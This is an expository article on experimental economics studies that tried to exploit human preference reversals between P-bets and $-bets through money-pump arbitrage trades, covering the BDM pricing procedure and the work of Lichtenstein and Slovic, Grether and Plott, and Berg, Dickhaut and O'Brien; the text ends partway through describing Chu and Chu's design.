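# Experiments that tried to money-pump preference reversals in human subjects

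## What a preference reversal is and how it is measured

A preference reversal occurs when two ways of measuring a person's preference give conflicting results. A person who sees two gambles side by side chooses one, but later, when pricing each gamble separately, puts a higher price on the other. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic first reported the pattern in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), and it has been reproduced many times since. It troubles economists because the standard theory of choice treats choices and prices as measures of the same preference. It also appears to leave people open to exploitation, because a trader who buys, sells and swaps gambles with them on their own stated terms can take their money and then repeat the trades. Economists and philosophers call such a set of trades a money pump, and many of them see the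 threat of one as a reason why rational preferences must be consistent. From the 1980s on, experimenters carried out these trades with real payments to find out whether people would keep losing money or make their answers consistent.

### The two bets

Reversals do not show up with just any gambles. Experimenters provoke them with pairs in which one gamble, the P-bet, offers a high probability of winning a modest sum, while the other, the $-bet, offers a low probability of winning a larger sum. Lichtenstein and Slovic used the following pair with stakes in points, and later experimenters took it over in dollars:

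- The P-bet gives 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and 1 chance in 36 of losing $1.
- The $-bet gives 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50.

The odd fractions come from the roulette wheel on which the experimenters played out the bets. A gamble's expected value, the average result over a great many plays, is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

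- P-bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) = $3.86
- $-bet: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) = $3.85

Experimenters deliberately make the two gambles nearly equal in value. If one were plainly better, most people would both choose it and price it higher, and there would be few reversals to observe. *Preference Reversal* (Braga 2003), a review of the early literature, describes an experiment in which the economist Glenn Harrison made the P-bet worth a dollar more than the other bet. Inconsistent answers fell to 10% of all choices, compared with 45% for the usual matched pairs.

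### Choosing, pricing and the BDM procedure

In the choice task, the subject sees both gambles and chooses the one she would rather play. The experimenter can easily give this choice real consequences by letting her play that gamble.

Prices are harder to measure, because a seller asked for her lowest price is likely to name a higher one. In ordinary bargaining, a high opening demand may pull the buyer's offer up. The experimenter wants the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that a person finds exactly as good as a given gamble. Most experimenters have tried to measure it with the BDM procedure, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. The subject owns the gamble and states a minimum selling price. A random device then draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the gamble and receives the offer; if it is lower, she keeps the gamble and plays it.

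Her stated price determines whether she sells the bet but not how much she receives for it, so she does best by stating what the bet is actually worth to her. Suppose the $-bet is worth exactly $4 to her, and the offer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $10.

- If she states $6 and the offer is $5, she keeps a gamble worth $4 to her and passes up $5. She is $1 worse off than if she had stated $4.
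- If she states $3 and the offer is $3.50, she has to sell for $3.50 something worth $4 to her. She is 50 cents worse off.
- If the offer falls outside the gap between her stated price and $4, the misstatement makes no difference.

So a price of $4 never does worse than any other price, and for some offers it does better. But a wrong price costs her little on average. If she overstates by $2, she loses money only when the offer lands between $4 and $6, which happens one time in five. The average loss is then $1, so the expected cost is 20 cents. In an actual experiment it can be far smaller, since subjects usually play only one of their many decisions for money. Harrison calculated from one dataset that inconsistent answers had cost subjects an average of 0.64 cents per decision, and he argued that nobody would think hard for so little. Braga replies that the calculation probably included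 only part of the cost, because an experimenter can see the gap between a subject's two stated prices but not her true certainty equivalents. Suppose her stated price for the $-bet is above her price for the P-bet, and the $-bet's true value to her is below that price by the same amount. The true cost is then four times the cost calculated from her stated prices.

The argument that subjects will answer honestly also assumes the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which holds that a preference between two gambles does not depend on what they have in common. Braga remarks that nobody seems to have noticed this assumption for more than a decade.

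### Where the two answers collide

A subject might choose the P-bet over the $-bet but price the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. If these prices are her certainty equivalents, she finds the $-bet as good as $5 and the P-bet as good as $3. She presumably prefers $5 to $3, so if her preferences are transitive, she prefers the $-bet to the P-bet, which contradicts her choice.

Ranking the bets from her prices requires transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Comparing that ranking with her choice requires procedure invariance, which means that a preference stays the same however the experimenter elicits it, for example by choice or by price. At least one of these assumptions must be false, unless her prices were not her certainty equivalents. Giving up transitivity would damage the usual economic theory of choice, but Braga considers giving up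 procedure invariance worse, because he takes it to be part of what any theory of rational choice means.

A subject's answers count as coherent in these experiments if she chooses the gamble she prices higher. In a standard reversal, she chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher. The opposite pattern, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, is called a non-standard reversal and is much rarer.

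### Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversal before they tested for it. In earlier work they had found that people's choices between gambles depended mainly on the probabilities, while their bids depended mainly on the amounts to win or lose. When one gamble offered a good chance of winning and the other a large prize, they therefore expected people to tend to choose the first but bid more for the second.

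Their first experiment involved 173 male undergraduates, who received payment for taking part but did not actually gamble. Each chose between the bets in a series of pairs and marked how strongly he preferred his choice. After about an hour of other work he saw the bets again, one at a time, and named a minimum selling price for each. The published results cover six pairs with no bet in common, which makes 1,038 responses. Multiplying out the published proportions gives these counts:

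| | P-bet priced higher | $-bet priced higher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the P-bet | 88 | 441 | 529 |
| Chose the $-bet | 32 | 477 | 509 |
| Total | 120 | 918 | 1,038 |

Subjects chose the P-bet and the $-bet about equally often, but they priced the $-bet higher more than seven times as often as the P-bet. Of the 173 men, 127 reversed every time they chose the P-bet, later putting a higher price on the $-bet paired with it. Indifference does not explain the reversals, since the men rated their preference for the P-bet about as strong when they later reversed (3.10 on a four-point scale) as when they stayed consistent (3.06).

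Could plain carelessness produce such a table? To find out, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that a subject truly prefers the P-bet with probability *p*, the same in both tasks, and that he misreports his preference at one error rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Write *a* and *b* for the proportions in the top row of the table and *c* and *d* for those in the bottom row. The error rates then cancel out, leaving

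*p*(1 − *p*) = (*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *d*) − (*b* + *c*)].

For the first experiment, the right-hand side is about 0.29. But *p*(1 − *p*) is at most 0.25, when *p* is one half, so no true preference rate fits the data. At one half, the model requires equal numbers of standard and non-standard reversals, but the table has 441 standard and 32 non-standard. Braga objects that this comparison tests only one set of values and does not refute the general idea of error.

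The second experiment used 49 pairs of bets and asked for buying prices, the most a subject would pay to play each bet, instead of selling prices. Standard reversals dropped to 27% of responses and non-standard ones rose to 13%. Sellers had priced the $-bets on average $3.56 above expected value, whereas buyers bid slightly below it. Selling prices are also a cleaner test, because paying for a gamble changes what a buyer stands to win and lose, so expected utility theory allows his bids to conflict with his choices.

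In their third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested 14 men individually, trained them at length in the BDM procedure, and played the bets for real. Each subject made every choice and set every price three times. Before the final round of each, the experimenter reminded him of his earlier answers and invited him to reconsider. Standard reversals still made up 32% of the final responses, compared with 5% for non-standard reversals.

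Afterwards the experimenter interviewed eleven of the men and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three gave in only when he explained how he could use their answers to keep taking their points without anyone playing a bet. The other two refused, insisting that both answers expressed what they really felt. No trades took place, so the episode shows how people respond when an experimenter describes the money pump to them and puts them under some pressure.

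College students answering questions for small stakes might not be typical. Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated their experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and 44 players who staked their own money (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972, published in a journal in 1973). On the favourable bets, the players chose the P-bet 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they priced the $-bet higher. They chose the $-bet 255 times and priced the P-bet higher in 25 of those cases.

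### Grether and Plott's attempt to make it go away

Economists had reasons to doubt these findings. Most of the early subjects had gambled with imaginary money. Those in the third experiment had played for points without knowing until the end how the points would convert into cash. They also played out every bet, so their expected earnings shifted during the experiment, which might have changed their appetite for risk. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, designed their experiments to remove these faults and, in their words, "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics."

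Grether and Plott used Lichtenstein and Slovic's pairs of bets, in dollars, and elicited prices with the BDM procedure. They paid one group a flat $7 regardless of their answers. For the other group, they drew one decision at random at the end and played it for real money, so any answer could affect a subject's pay, but earnings did not accumulate during the session. In a further experiment, they asked some subjects for the exact sum that would leave them indifferent between the money and the bet, without mentioning selling, in case the word "sell" had prompted subjects to bargain.

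Reversals persisted when the wording changed, and standard reversals far outnumbered non-standard ones whether or not real money was at stake. Grether and Plott counted that subjects contradicted 56% of their P-bet choices when pay was flat and 70% when they played for real money, and concluded that incentives had made the effect stronger. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) offered subjects a 70% chance of 24 yuan and a 25% chance of 80 yuan, and observed reversals on a scale comparable to earlier studies.

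### Three rates from the same answers

Whether payment really strengthened the effect depends on what one divides by. Grether and Plott, like most early researchers, took standard reversals as a share of the cases in which the subject chose the P-bet. One can equally take them as a share of the cases in which the subject priced the $-bet higher, or as a share of all responses. Braga recomputed Grether and Plott's results in all three ways, leaving out ties, which is why his figures run slightly above theirs:

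| Reversals as a share of | Standard, unpaid | Standard, paid | Non-standard, unpaid | Non-standard, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the bet that later got the lower price | 59% | 73% | 11% | 13% |
| Cases in which the rejected bet got the higher price | 39% | 32% | 22% | 46% |
| All responses | 29% | 26% | 6% | 8% |

In the top row, the rate of standard reversals is much higher with payment, while in the other two rows it is lower. Subjects playing for money in the top row chose the P-bet in 36% of cases, compared with 49% for the unpaid group. They also made slightly fewer standard reversals, but P-bet choices fell proportionally more, so the ratio of standard reversals to P-bet choices rose. In the middle row, the usual asymmetry even runs the other way among paid subjects, though the non-standard figure there is based on the 18% of responses in which they priced the P-bet higher.

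The choice of denominator also affects comparisons between studies. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel reran the experiment in 1982 with larger nominal stakes and reported a large drop in reversals from Grether and Plott's level. On the four pairs of bets that both studies used, reversals fell from 71% to 48% of P-bet choices, but only from 29% to 23% of all responses.

Braga advises choosing the denominator of the reversal rate according to which answers one thinks are at fault. Dividing by choices makes sense if choices reflect what people want and prices distort it, and dividing by prices makes sense if the opposite is true. For someone who plans to trade against reversals, the share of all responses is the practical figure, since it can be used to predict how many reversals a hundred pairs will yield.

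A fourth useful quantity is the surplus of standard over non-standard reversals. Random slips alone would produce reversals in both directions, so Braga treats the imbalance, rather than the total number of reversals, as what needs explaining. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that this surplus always equals the number of times subjects chose the P-bet minus the number of times they priced it higher. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, there were 441 standard and 32 non-standard reversals, and subjects chose the P-bet 529 times and priced it higher 120 times, so both differences are 409. In Grether and Plott's data, the surplus shrinks with payment, from 23% of responses to 18%.

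Even a clear surplus is weaker evidence than it looks, because O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a person with one stable preference can produce it if her choices and her prices contain different amounts of random error. Someone who truly prefers the P-bet might choose it nine times in ten but price it higher only six times in ten. O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 323 earlier experiments, some on preference reversals and some on a related method that elicits values through lists of choices. Under their strictest assumptions about error, only 20% gave results that they could statistically distinguish from stable preferences.

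Group totals, however, provide only a rough test. The same researchers also analyzed data that matched each person's choices with that person's prices. Using stronger assumptions about the form of the error, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings. Choices looked more cautious than prices in about half the groupings and less cautious in the rest. An experimenter who plans to trade with her subjects needs matched data anyway, because the trades exploit conflicts between a person's choices and that same person's prices.

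## How to turn a reversal into a losing round of trades

Take a subject who chose the P-bet over the $-bet but priced the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5. A trader who knows these three answers can take $2 from her before anyone plays a gamble. Braga describes the trades, which begin with the trader owning both bets:

1. The trader sells her the $-bet for $5, her stated price for it.
2. She hands back the $-bet and receives the P-bet in exchange, because she said she would rather play the P-bet.
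3. The trader buys the P-bet from her for $3, her stated price for that bet.

She has paid $5 and received $3. The trader owns both bets again and can start over. Economists call a risk-free profit arbitrage, so one cycle of these trades is an arbitrage round.

Her loss equals the gap between her two prices, because no money changes hands in the swap. It doesn't depend on the odds, the prizes or what she owns at the start. If she already owns the P-bet, the trader can buy it for $3, sell her the $-bet for $5 and then give her back the P-bet in exchange for the $-bet. She ends up with the P-bet she started with and $2 less.

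For a non-standard reversal, the trader makes the same trades with the two bets switched. Suppose she chose the $-bet but priced it at $3 and the P-bet at $3.50. The trader sells her the P-bet for $3.50, swaps it for the $-bet and buys that from her for $3, so she loses 50 cents. For either kind of reversal, the trader sells her the bet she priced higher, swaps it for the bet she chose and buys that from her at her lower price. If her answers are coherent, she chose the bet she priced higher, so the trader sells and buys back the same bet at the same price and makes nothing.

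Non-standard reversals usually earn the trader less than standard ones. A sensible subject will not price a P-bet above its top prize of $4, so she can price it only modestly above the $-bet. She could price a $-bet with a top prize of $16 at $8 or $10.

A subject is indifferent to trading a bet at exactly her certainty equivalent, but the trader can give her a reason to trade by improving each price by a cent. She then buys the $-bet for $4.99, sells the P-bet for $3.01 and loses $1.98.

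### Lichtenstein's interview with a student

In May 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein went through these trades with a male college student who had just finished an experiment, according to Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. The student had considered the pair of bets described earlier, with prizes of 400 and 1,600 points instead of $4 and $16. He had chosen the P-bet all three times he saw the pair, but he had bid 400 points for it every time and 500, 650 and then 550 for the $-bet.

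In the transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic later published, he gives a reason for each price. He bid 400 for the P-bet because that was the most he could win. He thought 550 was about right for the $-bet because it was roughly a third of the 1,600 prize, which he had about one chance in three of winning. Both reasons leave out the losses. He could also lose 100 points on the P-bet, so it was worth less than its full prize, and he would lose 150 points on the $-bet about two times in three. Each bet had an expected value of about 385 points.

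Lichtenstein pointed out that the subject had bid more for the bet he did not want to play. He found this "kind of strange" but was not troubled by it, and suggested that perhaps he just liked a sure thing. She then proposed the trades. He agreed that paying her 550 points for the $-bet would be reasonable, and he gladly swapped it for the P-bet. Before the last trade, he remarked that he was losing money. She bought the P-bet from him for 401 points, one more than he had asked, which put her 149 points ahead. He laughed at his own reasoning, asked how many times they were going to do this, and accepted that his answers were inconsistent.

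He was willing to consider changing something, and said he would look first at the 550. Lichtenstein told him he would have to lower it to 399 or less. He replied that he would be doing so "just to make myself look rational", since he did not think the bet was worth so little. They also discussed choosing the $-bet instead, but he still said he would be happier playing the P-bet. Lichtenstein gave up, telling him she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

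Because this was an unpaid conversation about points, the student lost nothing by keeping his answers. His reluctance is therefore weak evidence of what he would have done with his own money at stake. But the trades showed him that his three answers conflicted without helping him decide which one to give up, and real losses would not remove that difficulty.

### Would she really pay $5?

The student didn't object to the first trade, though he had good reason to. BDM prices are minimum selling prices, but the trader treats them as prices at which the subject would also buy, which the subject may never have meant.

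People often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden note in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007) that experimenters have repeatedly found this gap since 1984. Standard theory allows for a small difference between the two prices, but the observed gaps are too large for it to explain.

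The subject in the example might refuse to sell the $-bet for less than $5 but be willing to pay only $3.50 for it. If the trader respects both limits, she buys the $-bet for $3.50, swaps it for the P-bet and sells that for $3, so she loses 50 cents instead of $2. If she would pay only $2.80 for the $-bet, the trader loses 20 cents. The trader profits only when the subject's buying price for the $-bet is higher than her selling price for the P-bet, and the usual experiment does not measure her buying price.

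The averages from Lichtenstein and Slovic's first two experiments suggest how much this could matter. Sellers priced the $-bets $3.56 above expected value and the P-bets 7 cents below it, so a trader who used selling prices throughout could have made an average of more than $3.60 per round. Buyers in the second experiment, however, bid 4 cents below expected value for the $-bets, so a trader who sold the $-bets at buyers' prices and bought the P-bets at sellers' prices would have made only a few cents per round. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different people and different bets, and the averages include people who did not reverse.

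The subject's answers are still incoherent, because her two selling prices rank the bets one way and her choice ranks them the other way. A trader can avoid the disputed purchase by giving her the $-bet at the start. She swaps it for the P-bet and sells that for $3, so she ends up with $3 in place of a bet she had refused to sell for less than $5. But the trader has paid $3 for a gamble, which is not a sure profit, and cannot repeat the trades without giving her another $-bet or persuading her to buy one.

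If the trades are binding, the objection also affects the price a subject should state. She may have to buy as well as sell at that price, and Braga points out that a rational subject might then have to ignore the BDM instruction to state a minimum selling price. The experimenters who ran the trades for money knew of the problem. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) added groups that used a pricing method without this conflict, and Chu and Chu (1990) asked for "fair" prices.

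### What an inconsistency costs

In *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists* (1994), Harrison argued that an experiment is a fair test of a theory only if the reward for a better answer exceeds the trouble of working it out. He objected to the tiny stakes in ordinary reversal experiments for this reason. He thought the BDM procedure, as experimenters had used it, failed this requirement badly.

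The earlier BDM example, with offers spread evenly from $0 to $10, put the expected cost of overpricing a bet by $2 at 20 cents. If a subject overprices by *d* dollars, the chance of a costly offer is *d*/10 and her average loss when one comes is *d*/2, so her expected loss is

*d*/10 × *d*/2 = *d*²/20.

In Grether and Plott's design, each subject made six choices and set twelve prices, and only one of these 18 decisions counted for money. That reduces the expected loss from 20 cents to about 1 cent. In an arbitrage round, a subject whose prices are $2 apart loses the full $2.

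| Gap or overpricing | BDM, every task paid | BDM, one task in 18 paid | One arbitrage round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1.25 cents | 0.07 cents | 50 cents |
| $1 | 5 cents | 0.3 cents | $1 |
| $2 | 20 cents | 1.1 cents | $2 |
| $4 | 80 cents | 4.4 cents | $4 |

The table assumes that the subject's only mistake is overpricing the $-bet, by exactly the gap between her two prices. The BDM cost grows with the square of the mistake, so small mistakes cost her almost nothing.

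Harrison's average of 0.64 cents per decision came from an experiment that the economist Robert Reilly published in 1982. None of the 45 subjects lost more than 4 cents per decision on average. According to Harrison, if Reilly had paid for all 18 decisions, the average cost would have risen to 11.6 cents, but everyone's earnings would have risen too. A subject who priced all twelve bets at zero would have sold every one at an average offer of about $5 and could have expected about $60. Harrison thought 11 cents would seem trivial next to that.

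Braga replies that the true cost can be four times the visible one. If the $-bet was worth only $1 to the subject who priced the P-bet at $3 and the $-bet at $5, she overpriced the $-bet by $4, and her expected loss was 80 cents instead of 20. Braga adds that Harrison counted consistent answers as costless, although a subject can misprice both bets and still rank them in the same order as her choice.

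The reply shows that subjects had more reason to price carefully than Harrison's figures suggest. But it narrows the gap between the two procedures only slightly, because an 80-cent cost still averages only 4.4 cents when one task in 18 counts. The size of the cost may also matter less than whether subjects can see it. Harrison doubled the cost of a given mistake by halving the range of offers, and the 13 subjects who faced the halved range still reversed in 46% of cases, compared with 45% for the 14 who faced the full range. Braga suspects that subjects in such experiments do not notice the cost, because anyone able to work it out could also work out the right price. In an arbitrage round, a subject can see without calculating that she paid $5 and got $3 back.

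Under BDM, a subject loses money when her price differs from what the bet is worth to her, but in an arbitrage round she loses money only when her prices conflict with her choice. If she prices both bets at $9, the trader can take nothing from her, even if neither bet is worth close to $9 to her.

### Choices in designing a paid test

An experimenter who wants to run these trades for money first has to decide whether subjects may refuse them. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien made the trades binding, as did Chu and Chu. Binding trades give the stated answers real consequences and ensure that every reversal leads to a loss. If Lichtenstein had offered her student voluntary trades with real money, the student could have stopped at the swap, when he noticed he was losing.

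But if a subject had to accept the trades, her loss does not show that she would have accepted them freely. *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) proves that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Experimenters therefore need voluntary trades to test whether inconsistent people can be exploited. Binding trades are better for studying how people respond after someone has exploited them.

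Deciding whether to warn the subjects is harder. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, a philosophical paper, argues that a money pump reveals irrationality only if the agent knows the sequence of trades in advance, since anyone can lose to a better-informed opponent. It adds that a prudent agent who knows what is coming can avoid the standard money pump. A full warning thus makes a loss stronger evidence of irrationality, but also less likely. It may also change the answers, because a subject who expects to buy at her own stated price has a reason to price the $-bet low. Without a warning, subjects' first answers are easier to compare with those in earlier studies, but subjects can fairly say that nobody told them the rules. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien gave a partial warning. They told subjects that the experimenter could make any trade that agreed with their answers, but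 did not describe the money pump.

Running one round per reversal limits the loss to the price gap and shows whether a single loss is enough to change later answers. It does not show whether people would let the losses continue, which a money pump depends on. Repeated rounds can test this, but the subject's money may soon run out. Grether and Plott gave each subject a $7 credit, which would last for three rounds at $2 a round. If the trades are repeated until the subject becomes consistent, as Chu and Chu did, every subject who finishes will have given consistent answers, so the informative results are how many rounds she needed and what she does with the next pair.

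The timing of the losses affects how easily subjects can learn from them. If the trader acts straight after each pair, the subject can connect the loss with the answers that caused it. Loomes and colleagues find it easy to understand why an unambiguous loss within minutes should have a sobering effect. But they doubt that the results apply to ordinary markets, because people rarely meet such transparent money pumps outside confidence tricks. An experimenter who waits until the subject has answered everything can compare a full set of answers given before any trading loss with a second set given afterwards, but the subject then has to work out which of her many answers lost her money. Subjects can also be taught about money pumps without real losses, as Cherry and Shogren (2007) did with some of theirs, using hypothetical examples.

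Finally, the experimenter has to decide whether anyone will play the gambles. An arbitrage round does not require it, and leaving it out keeps luck from obscuring the loss. But if subjects have no chance of playing the gambles, their earnings don't depend on which one they prefer. Braga makes this criticism of Chu and Chu's design, in which subjects could protect themselves with any consistent set of answers, whether or not those answers reflected their preferences. Playing the gambles gives subjects a reason to care which one they get, but it can also change their answers without any arbitrage. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that answers about purely hypothetical gambles did not fit noisy maximization, the hypothesis that people have stable preferences but report them with random error. When the experimenters played the gambles out, even without paying the winnings,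 the answers shifted and the hypothesis could account for them. An experimenter who both plays the gambles and runs the trades therefore needs a comparison group that only plays the gambles, to tell which of the two changed the answers.

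## Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien's test with one arbitrage round per reversal

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, took real money from subjects who reversed and then asked them the same questions again. If losing money makes people consistent, the second set of answers should contain fewer reversals. People might also improve because they have done the task before, so other subjects answered both sets of questions without arbitrage.

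### The two runs

The experiment had two identical runs. According to Braga, each copied Grether and Plott's paid experiment, with its $7 stake, six pairs of bets and 18 tasks, one of which counted for real money.

In the arbitrage treatment, the experimenters traded with the subject after she had finished the 18 tasks and before they drew the one that counted. They ran one arbitrage round for each pair on which she had reversed. If she had reversed on three pairs, with price gaps of $1, $2 and $3, she lost $6 before she played anything. She then saw the same six pairs again.

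Before the first run, these subjects had been warned only that the experimenters might trade with them on their stated terms. By the second run, those who had reversed knew from experience that such trades could cost them money.

Berg and colleagues ran both treatments twice, once with BDM prices and once with the alternative pricing method that did not conflict with the trades. The results were basically the same. If reversals came mainly from people naming high selling prices that they would never pay, the alternative method should have produced fewer or smaller reversals.

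### Fewer reversals and smaller gaps

Braga combines the two pricing procedures and gives the averages in the first four rows of this table. Multiplying them gives the approximate losses in the last two rows.

| | First run | Second run | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals per subject, arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 | 34% |
| Reversals per subject, no arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 | 11% |
| Price gap per reversal, arbitrage | $3.27 | $1.77 | 46% |
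| Price gap per reversal, no arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 | 29% |
| Approximate loss per subject, arbitrage | $7.91 | $2.83 | 64% |
| Approximate loss per subject, no arbitrage | $9.05 | $5.73 | 37% |

The figures for the comparison group are the amounts a trader could have taken from subjects with one arbitrage round per reversal, but these subjects did not lose the money.

The product of the two averages equals the loss per subject only if the average gap weights every reversal equally. Suppose one subject reverses once with a gap of $1 and another reverses five times with gaps of $3. Together they lose $16, an average of $8. If each subject's gaps are averaged first and the two results are then averaged, the mean gap is $2. Multiplying that by the mean of three reversals gives only $6. The losses in the table could be off in the same way.

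Even so, the first round of trades seems to have been expensive. The average loss of about $7.91 is more than the $7 stake, and some subjects must have lost even more. Unless those subjects had to cover the excess from other earnings or their own money, they lost less than their answers implied.

How often people reverse is separate from how much each reversal costs them. Suppose a subject chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5. If she lowered the second price to $3.50, her loss would fall from $2 to 50 cents, but her choice would still contradict her prices, so the number of reversals would stay the same.

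The average gap can mislead too, because it depends on which reversals remain. A subject with gaps of $1, $2 and $6 has an average gap of $3. If she corrects only the $6 reversal, the average drops to $1.50, even though the other two gaps haven't changed. If she corrects only the $1 reversal, the average rises to $4. The arbitrage group's smaller average gap may therefore mean that subjects moved their prices closer together, or that they corrected their costliest reversals. The total loss avoids this problem, because either kind of improvement reduces it.

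In the arbitrage group, the average loss fell from $7.91 to $2.83 because subjects made fewer and smaller reversals. The reduction in size alone would have lowered the average loss to $4.28, and the reduction in number accounts for the rest of the drop.

### What subjects learned without losing money

The gaps narrowed by an average of $1.50 in the arbitrage group and $1.38 among subjects who never faced arbitrage, so the losses can't be credited with the whole improvement. The arbitrage group's fall is larger as a percentage because its gaps were smaller to begin with.

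The comparison subjects had little financial reason to improve. By the BDM formula given earlier, overpricing a bet by $4.79 costs about 6 cents on average when one task in 18 counts. But they had already priced every bet once and played out one decision, and Braga takes the smaller gaps as some evidence that experience alone reduces the size of reversals.

The number of reversals fell by 0.82 per subject with arbitrage and by only 0.21 without it, which is stronger evidence that arbitrage had an effect. Braga considers it the study's main result, "if unsurprising", that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them.

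An older experiment makes that contrast less impressive. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel had also run their tasks twice in 1982, playing one decision for real in between, with no arbitrage. In the group for which Braga gives both runs, reversals of both kinds combined fell from 38% of responses to 27%. In the arbitrage group, the average fell from 2.42 reversals on six pairs (40%) to 1.60 (27%). The comparison is loose because the experiments differed in their stakes and other details, but it shows that a fall of this size can occur without a money pump.

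The arbitrage group also differed from the comparison group in ways other than losing money. Its subjects had heard that the experimenters might trade with them, and the trades had shown them which of their answers conflicted. Seeing the conflict might have led them to change some answers even if the experimenters had returned their money. A group that went through the trades for no money would have separated the effect of seeing the conflict from the effect of losing money.

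### The groups differed before anyone lost money

In the first run, the arbitrage group averaged 2.42 reversals and the comparison group 1.89. No trades had taken place yet, so the losses cannot explain the difference.

If it was luck, part of the arbitrage group's later improvement may have been luck too, because a group that happens to make unusually many slips the first time will probably make fewer the second time, whatever happens in between. Braga reports the averages but not the number of subjects, the spread or any significance tests, so it is hard to say how large a difference chance could produce.

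As a rough calculation, suppose each group had 30 subjects, each with a 35% chance of reversing on any pair. By chance alone, the difference between the two group averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 reversals, and the difference between the falls in those averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The actual differences were 0.53 in the first run and 0.61 between the falls. Both are less than two standard deviations, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. With 120 subjects in each group, the same differences would be well above it.

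The warning about possible trades may also explain the results. The arbitrage group's average gap was $1.52 smaller, as would be expected if its members worried about the trades, but they also reversed more often, which seems to suggest that they didn't. Braga suggests that some subjects priced the $-bets low for fear of having to buy them. For example, a subject might choose the $-bet, which she would normally price at $5, and price the P-bet at $3. If she lowered the $-bet's price to $2.50 out of caution, her coherent answer would become a non-standard reversal with a gap of 50 cents. Enough answers like hers would raise the number of reversals and lower the average gap.

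The same caution could remove a standard reversal by someone who chose the P-bet, because it would lower their price for the $-bet. Braga's explanation therefore works only if cautious pricing created more reversals than it removed. Checking this would require separate counts of standard and non-standard reversals in the arbitrage group, and Braga notes that the published data are insufficient.

Because the groups started out unequal, the results also support two conflicting summaries. The changes between runs suggest that arbitrage mainly reduced the number of reversals, since the gaps fell by similar dollar amounts in both groups. In the second runs, however, the two groups reversed almost equally often (1.60 and 1.68 times per subject), but the average gap was $1.77 with arbitrage and $3.41 without, which suggests that arbitrage mainly reduced the size of reversals.

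The approximate losses depend less on this choice. The arbitrage group's loss was 13% below the comparison group's in the first run and 51% below it in the second. The arbitrage subjects ended up less exploitable whether one compares the changes or the final figures. It is uncertain how much of that came from fewer reversals and how much from smaller ones.

### Which reversals disappeared?

Berg and colleagues analysed the sum of all inconsistencies, so a fall in that sum could mean fewer standard reversals or only fewer random errors. Two of the three experimenters later argued in *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* that random error can account for much of the behaviour in paid experiments.

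The published results separate the two kinds of reversal only for subjects who used the BDM procedure and faced no arbitrage. These subjects reversed 51% of their P-bet choices and 24% of their $-bet choices in the first run, and 58% and 16% in the second. With experience, the rate of the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted therefore rose somewhat, while the rate of the opposite kind fell.

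These rates depend on how often subjects chose each bet, so they do not show how the raw number of standard reversals changed. They suggest that repeating the tasks did little to remove the main inconsistency. It is unknown whether the losses removed it in the arbitrage group, for which the breakdown would be most useful.

### Reversals after the losses

In the second run, the arbitrage group still reversed on 27% of pairs, about two-thirds as often as in the first. That rate is fairly ordinary for people who have never been exposed to a money pump. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* cites an earlier survey by the same team in which rates across experiments ranged from 22% to 54%, and the paid experiments it pools averaged 36%.

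The gap of $1.77 in the remaining reversals was still large compared with the bets' expected values, which ranged from about $1 to $4. A second set of trades could have taken about $2.83 from the average subject.

These second-run answers are also harder to excuse than the first. By then, anyone who had reversed had lost money in the trades on particular pairs and was about to see those pairs again. She could have remembered them and changed one answer for each, without discovering a general rule of consistency.

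That may have been harder than it sounds, because the losses came only after all 18 tasks, which made them hard to trace to particular answers, and subjects had only one chance to improve. Loomes and colleagues find it unsurprising that people quickly learn to avoid exploitation when they repeat the same tasks and lose money each time they reverse. Berg and colleagues' subjects had only partly learned to avoid it after a single round of losses.

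## Chu and Chu's test with arbitrage repeated until answers agreed

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, traded with a subject immediately after each inconsistent set of answers and kept trading until she became consistent. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, waited until a subject had finished all 18 tasks in a run, then put her through one arbitrage round for each reversal. Chu and Chu also dropped the BDM sales, and nobody played a bet, so a subject's answers could affect her earnings only through the trades.

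### One pair at a time

Each subject went through three pairs of bets individually. As Braga describes it, the procedure for each pair was:

1. The subject said which bet she preferred and stated a "fair" price for each.
2. If her prices agreed with her preference, nothing happened and she moved on to the next pair.
3. If they conflicted, the experimenters took her through one arbitrage round for real money.
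4. She then saw the same pair again and gave a new preference and new prices. The trades and questions continued until her answers agreed.
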